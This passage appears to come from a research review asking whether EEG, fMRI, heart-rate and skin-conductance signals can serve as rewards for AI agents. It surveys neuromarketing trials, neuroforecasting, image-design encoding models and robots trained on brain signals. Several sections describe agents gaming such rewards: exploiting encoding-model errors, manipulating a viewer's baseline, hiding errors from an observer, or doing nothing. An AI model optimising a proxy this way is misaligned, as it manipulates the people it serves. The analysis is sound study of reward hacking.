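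Some firms do offer evidence. Nielsen's *Reliability and predictive validity in consumer neuroscience* (2015) reports that EEG results from small samples can be stable and recur in new samples if the experiments are properly controlled.

### The trial with eight firms

In 2010 and early 2011 the Advertising Research Foundation, an industry body, compared the eight firms. It asked them to test commercials from various product categories, using their normal designs and procedures. Academic specialists in the firms' methods then reviewed the work. Large advertisers and television networks sponsored the project.

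Varan and colleagues analyzed the results and found "no common truth" among the firms. According to the Advertising Research Foundation's summary of their paper, the methods produced different results, and the firms disclosed too little for anyone to work out why. This criticism came from within the field. Varan had led the trial, according to Research Live's *ARF reveals results from neuromarketing review and plans expert network*, and owners of neuromarketing companies helped write the paper.

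Firms' scores can disagree even if some of them are useful. If two scores each correlate 0.5 with an advertisement's true effect, and their errors are unrelated, they will correlate only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 with each other. One firm may also have measured excitement while another measured attention. The firms also used different samples, procedures and formulas, and the trial could not determine how much each of these contributed to the disagreement.

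The result is still discouraging for an engineer looking for a reward. Policies trained on different firms' scores might learn to do quite different things, even with the same viewers, because part of what each policy learned would come from the firm's formula.

Stipp and Woodard drew a milder conclusion than Varan and colleagues. They thought the methods needed more validation and clearer definitions, but encouraged advertisers to use them early in the creative process, alongside established research. That is reasonable for a creative team looking for ideas about which scene to cut, because people will still judge the new version, but there is no such check when a machine trains on the scores these methods produce.

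### Sensors compared with questionnaires

The Foundation's second project used publicly known methods. In *Predicting Advertising Success Beyond Traditional Measures*, Venkatraman, Dimoka and colleagues (2015) showed 37 television commercials, each 30 seconds long, to 277 people. Of these, 186 answered questions about the commercials, and some also took an implicit association test, which infers attitudes from how quickly people sort words and pictures. Another 29 wore biometric sensors while a camera tracked their eyes, 33 lay in an fMRI scanner, and 29 wore EEG electrodes.

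The researchers wanted to predict each commercial's advertising elasticity, which is the percentage by which sales rise when advertising increases by 1%. With an elasticity of 0.14, for example, 10% more advertising raises sales by 1.4%. They had elasticities for 26 of the commercials, mostly estimated from sales and audience records.

Questionnaires predicted elasticity best. Liking, familiarity, recognition and purchase intent together raised the adjusted R² by 72% over a model that included only which company had made the commercial. Adjusted R² is the share of variation a model explains, with a penalty for each extra variable, so it can fall when a new measure adds little. Venkatraman and colleagues then added each of the other methods to the questionnaires in turn.

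| Method added to the questionnaires | People in the analysis | Change in adjusted R² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit association test | 58 | +8.0% | 0.471 |
| Eye tracking | 29 | −7.3% | 0.389 |
| EEG | 29 | −3.0% | 0.399 |
| fMRI | 29 | +59.4% | 0.011 |
| Biometrics | 29 | −29.6% | 0.949 |

Only fMRI made a statistically significant difference, raising the adjusted R² from about 0.54 to 0.86. The improvement came from activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps process rewards.

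This figure is impressive, but the model has 19 coefficients estimated from only 26 commercials. A model with so many coefficients for so little data can fit noise, and adjusted R² may not fully correct for this. After correction for the five methods tried, the p-value is slightly above 0.05. However, the researchers did choose their four brain regions in advance.

The study probably did not evaluate the implicit test fairly. Baron, Zaltman and Olson (2017) point out in *Barriers to advancing the science and practice of marketing* that each person apparently responded to only two images from each commercial, while good practice calls for 80 to 120 responses. EEG and eye tracking predicted elasticity moderately well when the model left out the questionnaires, so they may have captured much of the same information as the questionnaires. These measures could be useful where asking people is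 impractical, such as after every few seconds of a video.

The biometric results matter most for the video system, which rewards rises in skin conductance and heart rate. Skin conductance did not correlate significantly with liking, purchase intent or any other self-report. Heart rate did, but commercials that slowed the heart more were better liked (a correlation of 0.37) and raised purchase intent more (0.46), presumably because the heart slows when people pay attention. On this evidence, a system that rewarded a faster heart rate would favor the less popular commercials.

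Venkatraman and colleagues caution that averaging each signal over the whole commercial may have hidden brief responses that biometrics and EEG are good at catching. With only 29 people, they could also have missed a small effect.

### Forecasting a market from thirty brains

In 2012 Berns and Moore found that activity in the ventral striatum of 27 adolescents listening to song clips was related to the songs' later sales. Researchers have since made similar forecasts for microloan appeals, crowdfunding proposals, news summaries and video clips, according to *Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics*. The practice is called neuroforecasting.

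Genevsky, Tong and Knutson (2025), in *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice*, tested the claim that brain activity can predict what strangers will choose better than the scanned people's own choices can. In one set of scans, people decided whether to fund 36 film projects from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. In another, people watched 32 YouTube videos and could skip each one after a few seconds. The researchers then recruited 2,956 people online to choose between the film projects and 992 to say whether they would keep watching the videos.

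| Share of variation in online choices explained (R²) | Film projects | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Choices of the people in the scanner | 10% | 0.5% |
| Their brain activity | 25% | 22% |

The useful signal came from the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum. About 14 people were enough for a statistically significant forecast of the film choices, and about 23 for the videos.

Genevsky and colleagues explain the result with a simple model in which the value that person *i* places on option *o* has two parts:

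U(*i*, *o*) = V_shared(*o*) + V_individual(*i*, *o*)

Nucleus accumbens activity is thought to reflect a quick emotional reaction that most people share. A person's choice also depends on memories, circumstances and tastes that others do not share, so it predicts other people's choices less well than nucleus accumbens activity does. In support of this, the scanned people's responses were more alike in the nucleus accumbens than in the medial prefrontal cortex, which combines such considerations.

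However, individual tastes should partly cancel out when choices are averaged across a group. Even if the variance in individual tastes were ten times that in shared taste, the average choice of 32 people would still correlate about 0.87 with the average of a large population. So the small sample alone probably doesn't explain why the choices were such poor predictors. Genevsky and colleagues also suggest that the scanned group, whose average age was about 24 in one experiment and 25 in the other, had different tastes from the public. The film results fit this explanation. Among the quarter of online participants most like the scanned group, the scanned people's choices explained 19% of the variation, nearly as much as their brain activity (21%). Among the quarter least like them, their choices explained only 8% and their brain activity 23%. The video results fit less well, because the scanned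 people's choices explained almost nothing even among the most similar participants.

The experiment replicates earlier forecasts with new participants in the market, but it reuses the brain scans from those studies, including *When Brain Beats Behavior* (2017), so it can't show that scans of a new group would produce the same forecasts. The online choices also matched the real markets poorly. They correlated only 0.12 with the original outcomes for the film projects and 0.24 for the videos, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

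Brian Knutson, one of the three researchers, also coauthored the earlier microloan, crowdfunding and video studies, so these are not independent confirmations.

Baron and colleagues raise another general problem, which critics have nicknamed "voodoo correlations". Brain studies sometimes report correlations of 0.7 to 0.9 with behavior, which are hard to believe for such noisy measurements. Researchers can get such correlations by searching the whole brain for the spot that best matches behavior and then reporting the correlation at that spot. If someone compared 1,000 independent signals, all unrelated to sales, with the sales of 20 products, the best correlation would typically be about 0.66 by chance. Genevsky and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing their brain regions beforehand, as Venkatraman and colleagues had.

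The broadest evidence is a pooled analysis of raw data from 16 fMRI experiments, with 572 participants and 739 messages ranging from advertisements to health campaigns. In *Brain activity explains message effectiveness*, Scholz, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that brain activity related to reward and to thinking about other people was associated with more effective messages, both among participants and among the public. Brain activity also provided information about the public's response that participants' own ratings did not.

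*Neuroimaging data reveals a “common currency” for effective communication* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the researchers described the effect on the public as small, at 0.22 standard deviations. If successful and unsuccessful messages differed by this much on a brain measure and followed bell-shaped curves, the accuracy index would be Φ(0.22/√2), or about 0.56, compared with a median of 0.86 for the polygraph in laboratory studies. The comparison is rough, since detecting a lie about a mock theft is a different task from picking a successful poster, and effects varied between kinds of message. But it suggests that the high R² values from single experiments are a poor guide to what designers can expect across varied content.

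The pooled data came from the researchers' own experiments, so they are not an independent replication. They do show that the relationship isn't confined to one product or laboratory.

### Which EEG measures are reliable?

Few engineers could train a system on people in an fMRI scanner. According to the market research firm Ipsos (2020), EEG is much cheaper and more portable, but it is less informative about deep structures such as the ventral striatum because the voltage weakens with distance.

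Van Diepen, Boksem and Smidts (2024) tested the reliability of six common EEG measures by recording 116 people while they watched 13 commercials. Four were signal strength in the alpha, beta, theta and gamma frequency bands. The fifth, alpha asymmetry, compares alpha activity on the left and right sides of the head, and the industry uses it as a sign of pleasantness or of the urge to approach something. The sixth, intersubject correlation, is how closely different viewers' signals rise and fall together.

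Intersubject correlation was the most reliable EEG measure, according to MediaCat's *Study shows which brainwaves are best for ad testing*. The researchers rated its reliability as excellent, alpha and beta as good, and alpha asymmetry as poor. Intersubject correlation was also the only measure that could reliably distinguish between versions of the same commercial. Nagel's *How Reliable Are EEG Metrics in Ad Testing* reports that most measures needed at least 30 to 40 people for stable results. Showing the commercials up to three times helped, but further viewings could bore people.

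The poor result for alpha asymmetry is surprising because it is the EEG measure most directly meant to show whether a response is positive. A 2022 review, *A systematic review of the prediction of consumer preference using EEG measures*, reports that researchers consider frontal asymmetry the best measure of motivational valence. Both findings can be true if asymmetry reflects approach on average but is too noisy to rank a handful of commercials. If so, its frequent use in small studies would explain some of the conflicting results. Venkatraman and colleagues measured it in 29 people and found that it did not predict elasticity.

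A measure that is reliable in a group can be nearly useless for one person. If a single viewer's reading has reliability ρ, the average of *n* viewers has reliability

*n*ρ / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

A measure that reaches a reliability of 0.80 with 35 viewers therefore has a reliability of only about 0.10 with one. A market researcher can recruit 35 viewers, but the video system has a single observer. Averaging that person's readings over many videos would reduce random noise, but it would not help if the readings responded to the wrong thing.

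Intersubject correlation requires other people's recordings of the same video, and it rises when everyone reacts alike, whatever the reaction is. A sudden scream could well synchronize an audience better than a joke that only half of them find funny. *Audience preferences are predicted by temporal reliability of neural processing* (2014) nevertheless linked this kind of similarity, in EEG from only 12 people, to the public's ratings of Super Bowl commercials. Advertisers pay a great deal to make those commercials entertaining, so perhaps viewers usually like the ones that hold their attention.

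EEG can also slightly improve predictions based on what people report. In *Machines learn neuromarketing*, a program that used both questionnaires and EEG could tell a person's most preferred product from their least preferred one 68.5% of the time, about four percentage points better than with questionnaires alone. That gain might justify the cost for a company launching a product. But if EEG were the only source of reward, it would have to work without the questionnaires, which supplied most of that accuracy.

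### Attention, wanting, buying and approving

In *Measuring Neural Arousal for Advertisements and Its Relationship With Advertising Success*, Eijlers, Boksem and Smidts (2020) used a separate task to identify an EEG pattern of arousal, then looked for it while people viewed advertisements. Advertisements that produced more arousal were more noticeable to the public, but people may have had a worse attitude toward them. Using this signal as a reward for pleasing viewers could therefore favor advertisements they like less, though a company that wants its name remembered might accept that.

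The direction of the relationship also varies with the kind of response. In *The Effectiveness of Online Messages for Promoting Smoking Cessation Resources* (2020), smokers viewed anti-smoking banners in an fMRI scanner. Banners that evoked brain responses more like the patterns for negative emotion and vividness drew fewer clicks in the real campaign. In the pooled analysis by Scholz and colleagues, however, activity in regions linked to emotion generally went with success among the public. Instructing a machine to evoke more emotional response is therefore not safe, even when the only aim is to get clicks.

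Neuroscientists also distinguish "wanting", the motivation to pursue a reward, from "liking", the pleasure of having it. The two usually go together, but experimenters have separated them by changing levels of the neurotransmitter dopamine. Venkatraman and colleagues associate the ventral striatum more with wanting. Across their 26 commercials, its activity was the strongest brain predictor of sales, yet it had a correlation of only −0.03 with how much people said they liked the commercial. This shows that a signal can forecast sales while carrying almost no information about whether people enjoyed the commercial. It doesn't show that buyers were dissatisfied, because liking a commercial is different from liking the product.

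In their neuroforecasting experiments, Genevsky and colleagues averaged brain activity over only the first four seconds of each project or video. Online participants watched 15 seconds of a video before saying whether they would keep watching. The forecast was therefore about whether the opening made people want more, and nobody asked them afterward whether the video had been worth their time.

Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex predicted the scanned people's own choices but not the crowd's. If Genevsky and colleagues are right, nucleus accumbens activity forecasts the crowd's choices well because it doesn't reflect each person's particular circumstances. Those circumstances are much of what a person would consider in deciding whether a purchase was wise. This is a reason to distrust nucleus accumbens activity in a system that serves one observer, even though it is the best signal for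 forecasting markets.

People can also buy things that they don't approve of on reflection. Suppose that 100 people see one advertisement for a course, and 10 buy the course, of whom 6 later regret it. Another 100 see a plainer advertisement, and 6 buy the course, of whom 1 regrets it. The first advertisement produces more sales but only 4 satisfied buyers, while the second produces 5. A signal that perfectly predicted sales would rank the first advertisement higher, and so would a policy trained on that signal.

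When people know what they are getting, as with a coffee they buy every week, their choices are probably better evidence of what they value than anything they say later. This is less clear for a first purchase prompted by an advertisement, because the buyer has not yet tried the product. Repeat purchases, refunds and later ratings would all be better evidence of approval or disapproval than a first sale, though people can also keep buying things they wish they didn't.

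### Forecasts for content that already exists

Nobody had designed the content in these studies to produce the signal. The commercials in Venkatraman and colleagues' study had already run in national campaigns, and the film projects and videos came from public websites. Filmmakers raising money on Kickstarter were trying to appeal to people, and any effect on the nucleus accumbens was incidental. The forecasts therefore resemble the earlier example of choosing among 1,000 ordinary videos, where the proxy worked well.

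Brain activity in the ventral striatum may forecast sales because an advertisement that makes people want the product also activates the region. But many other things might activate it too. A picture of appetizing food in a car insurance advertisement, for example, might do so without making anyone want the insurance. If few existing insurance advertisements show food, this would hardly affect the correlation researchers measure, but a policy rewarded for the activity might soon learn to add food pictures.

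Researchers are already interested in using these signals to design messages. Genevsky and colleagues mention that a positive face in a microloan appeal can increase nucleus accumbens activity, and that such appeals are more likely to receive money. They suggest that such findings could identify "levers for intervention". Scholz and colleagues told Dolan that a major goal is to design messages that activate the reward and social systems and test whether those messages are more effective. Such an experiment would test whether raising the signal causes success, which correlations cannot establish. To test approval, researchers would also have to ask people later whether they were glad they had responded. Encoding models, which predict the brain's response to an image, sound or text, could make design much cheaper because researchers would not have to scan someone for every draft.

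## Can content be designed to produce a chosen brain response?

Content can be designed to produce a chosen brain response to some extent. Researchers have designed pictures that raised the average response of the amygdala, a region deep in the brain involved in emotion, in people they had never scanned before. But the designed pictures worked no better than the best photographs from a large collection, and the evidence that pictures can lower a response is weaker.

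To design an image that strongly activates a chosen brain region, researchers first scan people's brains while they view thousands of images, and train an encoding model to predict the region's response to each image. A program then searches for an image with a very high predicted response. The researchers check the result with a second encoding model that was not used in the search. Finally, they scan people viewing the new image to find out whether the response occurs.

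The approach began with animals. In 2019, Walker and colleagues (in mice) and Bashivan and colleagues (in macaques) used an encoding model's predictions to adjust the pixels of images. *NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025) reports that the resulting images drove the animals' neurons. Many newer methods use an image generator, which makes the results look more like photographs. But a face in the output may reflect the generator's tendency to draw faces rather than the brain region's preference for them, as *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) points out.

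### How the search works

NeuroVolve, the method that Chen and colleagues developed, starts from an ordinary image and converts it into 12,288 numbers that describe its content. Call this list of numbers *q*, and call the response that the encoding model predicts from it *m*(*q*). The program calculates how much *m* would change if each number rose slightly, then moves all the numbers in the direction that raises *m*. In simplified form, each step is

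*q*_new = *q* + η∇*m*(*q*)

where ∇*m*(*q*) is the list of those slopes and η sets the size of the step. After a few hundred steps, an image generator turns the numbers back into a picture. To lower a response, the program moves in the opposite direction. It can also combine aims. When it raised the predicted response of a face-selective region and lowered that of a region selective for places, it produced faces against plain backgrounds.

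Tang, Salehi and colleagues (2026), in *NEvo*, extended the idea to video with a search that doesn't need gradients. The search starts with 20 text descriptions, uses a generator to turn them into images or two-second videos, and scores each one with an encoding model. It keeps the best 30%, mixes their attributes, such as subject, lighting and camera movement, and makes some random changes before the next round. A full search takes 400 evaluations for images and 200 for videos. As expected, it produced faces for the face-selective region and coherent motion for regions that respond to movement. But Tang and colleagues tested the videos only on an encoding model, and they present the results as predictions for future experiments on people.

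### Why the second model matters

An encoding model can be accurate for ordinary photographs but badly wrong about an image designed to raise its prediction. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, showed this with encoding models built on 14 different neural networks. In one example, a barely visible change to a photograph of a face pushed the predicted response of a face-selective region far outside its expected range. The same amount of noise in a shuffled pattern had almost no effect. The researchers did not scan anyone looking at the altered images, but a real brain is unlikely to react so strongly to a change the viewer can hardly see.

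A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that an encoding model adds up 10,000 features of an image, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If a program changes every feature by 0.02 in the direction that raises the prediction, the total change is

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and typically move the prediction by only

√10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.02

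If the signs of a second model's weights are unrelated to those of the first, the designed change affects the second model no more than a random change would. A jump of 2 in the first model's prediction, with little movement in the second's, suggests that the search has found an error in the first model. McNeal and Ratan Murty found that changes designed against one standard model often failed to affect others. Changes designed with models trained to resist such changes carried over better.

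Another reason NeuroVolve needs a second model is that the first scores only the 12,288 numbers, not the finished picture. The second is used to check that the picture still has the intended effect.

Even so, Chen and colleagues warn that the search may exploit prediction errors on unfamiliar images. Their two models may well share some mistakes because both learned from scans of the same eight people. The second model also helped select the final images, so its scores for those images are probably too high.

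Stopping the search early gives some further protection. In the amygdala experiment, the program generated five pictures after every ten steps and averaged the second model's predictions for them. Chen and colleagues then used the earliest point at which this average had reached 95% of its largest change. Suppose the predicted response rises by 0.95 in the first 150 steps and by only 0.05 in the next 350. Stopping at step 150 loses only that 0.05, and the image stays closer to the photographs both models learned from. Chen and colleagues said they stopped early for variety, because later images tended to look alike. But one would also expect the search to exploit errors most when it runs long for a tiny predicted gain, as in the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

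### Raising and lowering the amygdala's response

Chen and colleagues estimated amygdala responses by averaging the predictions of models for eight people who had each viewed at least 9,000 photographs in a scanner. From 72,000 photographs, they picked the 65 with the highest predicted response, the 65 with the lowest and the 65 closest to zero, which served as neutral images. NeuroVolve then turned each neutral image into one picture meant to raise the response and another meant to lower it. The pictures meant to raise it mostly showed faces with strong expressions, including smiles and open mouths, while those meant to lower it mostly showed buildings and vehicles, with no people.

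Seven new participants viewed the images in a scanner, and the researchers excluded one who had moved too much. The other six saw all 325 images twice, for two seconds each time, and pressed a button whenever an image repeated.

| Comparison of amygdala responses | p-value |
|---|---|
| Highest-ranked photographs above neutral | < 0.001 |
| Pictures designed to raise the response above neutral | < 0.001 |
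| Lowest-ranked photographs below neutral | 0.002 |
| Pictures designed to lower the response below neutral | 0.088 |
| Designed pictures against highest-ranked photographs | 0.870 |
| Designed pictures against lowest-ranked photographs | 0.741 |

Pictures designed to raise the response did so, but pictures designed to lower it did not lower it significantly. This is not strong evidence that designed pictures can't lower a response, because the lowest-ranked photographs did lower it, and the pictures designed to lower it did not differ significantly from those photographs.

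These p-values come from averaging the six people's responses and comparing the images, so they are weak evidence about how other people would respond. In a stricter analysis that allowed for differences between participants, the response was still higher to the pictures designed to raise it than to the neutral ones, though the evidence was weaker (p = 0.034). When the researchers applied this analysis to the left and right amygdala separately and corrected for the number of brain regions tested, neither the photographs nor the designed pictures significantly lowered the response.

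Polygraph research also has better evidence for raising responses than for lowering them, but the reasons may differ. Few examinees have practiced lowering a response. With pictures, a neutral image may already produce close to the lowest response that any picture can.

The designed pictures had side effects. Those meant to raise the amygdala's response produced different responses from the corresponding photographs in 78 of 378 brain regions, and those meant to lower it did so in 84. Both kinds produced stronger responses in some visual areas, perhaps because of their bright colors and textures. A policy rewarded for the response of one region could also have unintended effects on many others.

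### MindPilot's simulated and human tests

*MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses EEG instead of a scanner to search for images that evoke the same brain response as a target image. The system shows some images, compares the EEG responses with the target response, and uses the comparison to choose or generate the next images.

Li and colleagues ran most of their tests on a model that simulates EEG instead of on a person. The best simulator's output correlated with real recordings at 0.34, close to the 0.39 they estimated as a lower bound on the best correlation achievable with such noisy data. In one set of simulations, the average similarity to the target response rose from 0.60 for random images to 0.74 after one round and 0.85 in the best round.

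Another simulation compared EEG guidance with random guidance. The images' similarity to the target image was 0.71 with EEG guidance and 0.57 with random guidance, while the similarity of the simulated EEG responses was 0.55 and 0.52, respectively. The feedback clearly helped the system find the right kind of picture, but by this measure it changed the simulated brain response only slightly.

Li and colleagues then tested ten people. Each memorized a target image for a minute and viewed other images for five seconds apiece while their real EEG guided the search. Over ten rounds, the participants rated the images as increasingly similar to the target. The EEG-based scores correlated with these ratings, but that analysis left out four people with poor recordings, and the researchers report no numerical cutoff for excluding them.

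They also describe no comparison with images chosen without EEG feedback, so it is hard to say how much the feedback contributed. To save time, the system did not remove the voltages that eye movements and muscles produce. Some of the useful feedback may therefore have come from the participants' eyes or faces.

In a separate task, participants rated how each image made them feel, from 0 for sad to 1 for happy, and the average rose from 0.45 to 0.60 over ten rounds. The search used these ratings and no EEG data, so the result is not evidence that a brain signal can steer a machine toward images people enjoy. It suggests that a program can find more pleasant pictures by asking people how they feel, a step that a physiological approval signal is supposed to make unnecessary.

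Li and colleagues acknowledge that quite different images can produce similar EEG responses, so a system might reproduce the target response perfectly and still show an image unlike the target.

### TRIBE v2 and advertising

Meta's TRIBE v2 is an encoding model that predicts fMRI responses to video, sound and language. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people. The researchers trained the model on only about 452 of those hours, from 25 people, and kept the other 695 people for testing.

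Without retraining, TRIBE v2 predicted a new group's average response more accurately than most individual members' scans did. For the group with the clearest recordings, its predictions correlated with the average response at nearly 0.4, about twice the median member's correlation. The model also reproduced well-known findings, such as that certain brain regions respond more strongly to faces, places or written words.

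The model's predictions were two to three times less accurate for structures deep in the brain than for the cortex, the brain's outer layer. One of those deep structures is the nucleus accumbens, whose activity gave the neuroforecasting experiments their best forecasts of what crowds choose. d'Ascoli and colleagues also call it a fundamental limitation that the model treats the brain as a "passive observer" and does not predict what people do.

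None of their experiments tested advertisements or purchases, but people have begun using the model to evaluate advertisements. *Ad Brain Scorer*, a public web demonstration, runs an uploaded advertisement through TRIBE v2 and scores it on seven dimensions supposedly relevant to its effectiveness. No published controlled study appears to show that editing an advertisement to raise such scores makes it more effective.

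The nearest test had a negative result. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, ran the released TRIBE model on 48 YouTube videos and compared the overall strength of the predicted brain response with the moments viewers replayed most. After they controlled for position in the video, the correlation was 0.06, which was not significantly different from zero. Loudness alone did about as well (0.04). The predicted responses did not forecast which videos had more views or likes either.

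A more elaborate analysis produced a correlation of 0.47, but Sahu and Pandey got the same figure without the brain predictions, using only the average replay pattern of other videos. People tend to replay similar parts of most videos, so anyone who trained a machine on replay data could easily mistake this shared pattern for evidence that the brain predictions work. The study doesn't settle the question, because all the videos were already popular and the test covered only the cortex, leaving out the nucleus accumbens.

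Other uses of TRIBE v2 have had mixed results. *Predicted Cortex Is Not a Domain-General Prior* (Rodrigues, 2026) tested whether the model's predicted brain responses forecast how well people would remember short videos better than the visual features from which it computes them. The predicted responses did worse in one collection of videos (a correlation of 0.54 against 0.59) and better in another (0.42 against 0.37). *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (2026) found that the model reproduced the direction of 11 of 14 effects from earlier scans of people viewing data visualizations. Random guessing would match at least 11 about 3% of the time if the effects were independent. The model seemed better at predicting responses to what people saw than to their engagement in a task.

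An advertiser who relies on such a score is using predicted brain responses as a proxy for real ones, which are themselves a proxy for sales. If predicted responses correlate 0.4 with real ones, real ones correlate 0.5 with sales, and the errors are unrelated, predicted responses will correlate only 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 with sales. Optimizing content for the score could weaken both correlations.

### A policy's power over the observer

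An encoding model would let a policy test thousands of drafts before showing the viewer anything. The policy might learn to exploit the model's errors, but readings from the real viewer would expose those errors because the predicted response would not occur.

The more serious failure is a response that occurs but doesn't indicate approval. Neither a second encoding model nor a scan can detect this. Chen and colleagues showed that their pictures raised the amygdala's response, but they report no ratings of whether anyone liked the pictures. Better encoding models would make the chosen response easier to produce, but wouldn't make it a better sign of approval.

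The experiment also suggests that a policy may not need to create anything. For this one brain response, the top 65 of 72,000 photographs, or about 0.09%, matched the designed pictures. In a very large library, a policy with a good encoding model could find the kind of extreme material that made selection risky in the earlier video example.

These results give some support to the prediction that a policy will manipulate its baseline. The pictures designed to raise the amygdala's response differed in their effect even more clearly from those designed to lower it than from the neutral images. A policy rewarded for increases could therefore show buildings before faces. But Chen and colleagues did not test such sequences, because they showed images of the same kind together in blocks.

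A policy that serves one observer might produce stronger responses than this experiment suggests, because the amygdala pictures relied on averages from eight other people. In earlier work that Chen and colleagues cite, images tailored to an individual drew stronger responses in some visual regions than images tailored to someone else. A system that recorded the same viewer every evening could collect the data for such tailoring, although the viewer's responses might fade as the content became familiar.

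## What happens when agents are trained on brain, bodily or arousal signals?

Agents trained only to produce signs of human arousal have produced them and ignored their tasks. Adding a human signal to an ordinary task reward has often helped agents learn faster, although too much of it can stop them from doing the task. Most of these experiments used recorded or predicted responses rather than a live observer, so they are better evidence of what agents learn than of how those agents would affect a person.

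Most of the systems combine the two rewards in a weighted sum:

reward = (1 − *w*) × task reward + *w* × human signal

If the weight *w* is 0, only the task counts, and if it is 1, only the signal counts. Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence, because the rewards can differ in size and frequency. Suppose *w* is 0.5, the signal gives a reward of 0.8 every three seconds, and the task gives 0.005 for each of the 30 steps in that time. The signal then contributes 0.4 and the task only 0.075.

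### Robots that learn from perceived errors

In two studies from 2025, a simulated robot arm learned partly from error-related potentials, the brain responses that occur when a person perceives a mistake. A program first has to recognize the response in a noisy EEG recording. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a small neural network on two-second recordings from people watching a real robot, each labeled by whether the robot had just made an error. The network estimates the probability *p* that a new recording contains an error response, and the agent receives a reward of 1 − *p*.

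The arm had to pick up a can and carry it to a goal without hitting four obstacles. The researchers repeated the training five times with each of 12 people's recordings. With the brain signal, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts in the last third of training. Without it, when the arm received only rewards for success and penalties for collisions, its success rate was 0%. When it also received rewards for staying close to a path the researchers had worked out in advance, it succeeded 54% of the time.

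The decoder was right about 70 to 90% of the time for most people. That can be enough to train a robot, but only if the decoder's mistakes are random. Suppose it is right 80% of the time and 10 of every 100 actions are errors. It flags 8 of the errors but also 18 of the 90 correct actions, so most of its flags are false. But it flags 80% of errors and only 20% of correct actions, so over thousands of repetitions correct actions receive more reward on average. If people regularly react to fast, correct movements as if they were errors, the robot will learn to move slowly.

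Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, trained a simulated arm for longer on a similar task and varied the weight of the brain signal. They multiplied 0.5 − *p* by the weight, where *p* is the decoder's estimated probability that an action is an error, and added the result to the task reward, so likely errors lowered the reward. With a weight of 0.3, an action with an estimated 90% chance of being an error reduces it by 0.12.

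| Weight of the brain signal | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.7 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.4 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.9 |

With the largest weight, the arm did worse than with no brain signal. Kim and colleagues suggest that a strong but noisy signal made the arm too cautious, which would also explain why it had the fewest collisions. The success rates had standard deviations of 32 to 45 percentage points, so the differences between neighboring weights may be chance. In the experiment with the can, the largest of three weights (0.7) worked best. The tasks and reward formulas differed, so a designer would probably have to find a suitable weight by trial and error. That requires a separate measure of success, which is much harder to get when a system is supposed to please a viewer than when a robot is moving a can.

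Both experiments used the same public set of EEG recordings instead of a live observer, and the papers don't explain how the researchers matched a person's reaction to one robot with the actions of another. If they played the recordings regardless of what the simulated arm did, the agent could not have learned from the signal which actions were wrong. If they chose an error recording whenever the arm made an error, the useful information came from their own definition of an error and the EEG only added noise. In either case, the arm could not influence anyone's brain. A robot with a live observer could, and since the brain response depends on the observer noticing an error, the robot might get more reward by making its errors harder to see.

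### A car that learned from drivers' pulses

The idea of adding a bodily signal to a task reward goes back at least to *Visceral Machines* (McDuff and Kapoor, 2018). Four people each drove a simulated car through a maze for about 20 minutes with a pulse sensor on one finger. Under stress, the body diverts blood away from the fingers, and the pulse wave there shrinks. McDuff and Kapoor trained a neural network to predict the size of the pulse wave from the driver's view. They then made the prediction part of a driving agent's reward, so the agent received more reward for views that the network associated with a calm driver.

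The agent had one of three tasks: drive fast, get far from the start, or find a goal. If it collided with something, it lost 10 points and the attempt ended. McDuff and Kapoor averaged ten training runs for each setting and found that a mixture of the pulse and task rewards worked better than either alone. A weight of about 0.75 on the pulse signal and 0.25 on the task gave some of the best results. With more weight on the pulse, the car stayed safe by barely moving. With no pulse signal, it learned more slowly and kept crashing early.

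The pulse helps because a driver's pulse wave often shrinks as the car nears a wall, whereas the collision penalty arrives only when the car hits it. The agent can therefore learn which actions are dangerous without crashing each time. The predicted pulse also worked better than a simple reward for distance from the wall. McDuff and Kapoor think the network had also learned to detect other dangers, such as turning at high speed.

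They also tried reducing the pulse's weight over time, to 1/*N* in attempt *N*, so that it supplied the whole reward in the first attempt, half in the second and 1% by the hundredth. The agent then drove longer before crashing than with the fixed weight, because it learned to avoid collisions first. This is a sensible way to use a proxy that helps early in training but is misleading if the agent optimizes it for too long.

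The main results came from the least accurate of the four individual networks, each trained on one driver. The others gave similar results, so the method doesn't seem to need very precise predictions. But it does need a task reward, because an agent rewarded only for keeping a driver calm can stop the car, just as a robot arm penalized for perceived errors can avoid them by doing very little.

### Heart rate and skin conductance from real users

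*PulseRide* (Zahid, Scott and colleagues, 2025) trained a wheelchair on its users' actual heart rates. The chair learns when to help push and for how long, and it receives a reward for keeping the user's exertion moderate. Each user first pushed the chair for 135 seconds at low, medium and high effort to set personal limits, then trained with it for 20 minutes. In preliminary tests with ten people, users' heart rates stayed in the moderate zone up to 71.7% longer than with a manual wheelchair.

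This is good evidence that a machine can learn something useful from a live bodily signal, but it is a much easier case than approval. The designers wanted to control exertion, which heart rate measures fairly directly, and the chair gained nothing by raising the heart rate beyond the target range.

A checkers-playing robot comes closer to rewarding approval. Chu, Gottumukkala and Barhorst (2025), in *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot*, gave the robot's emotional score a weight of two-thirds and the state of the game a weight of one-third. The emotional score is

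± (1 − e^(−*n*))

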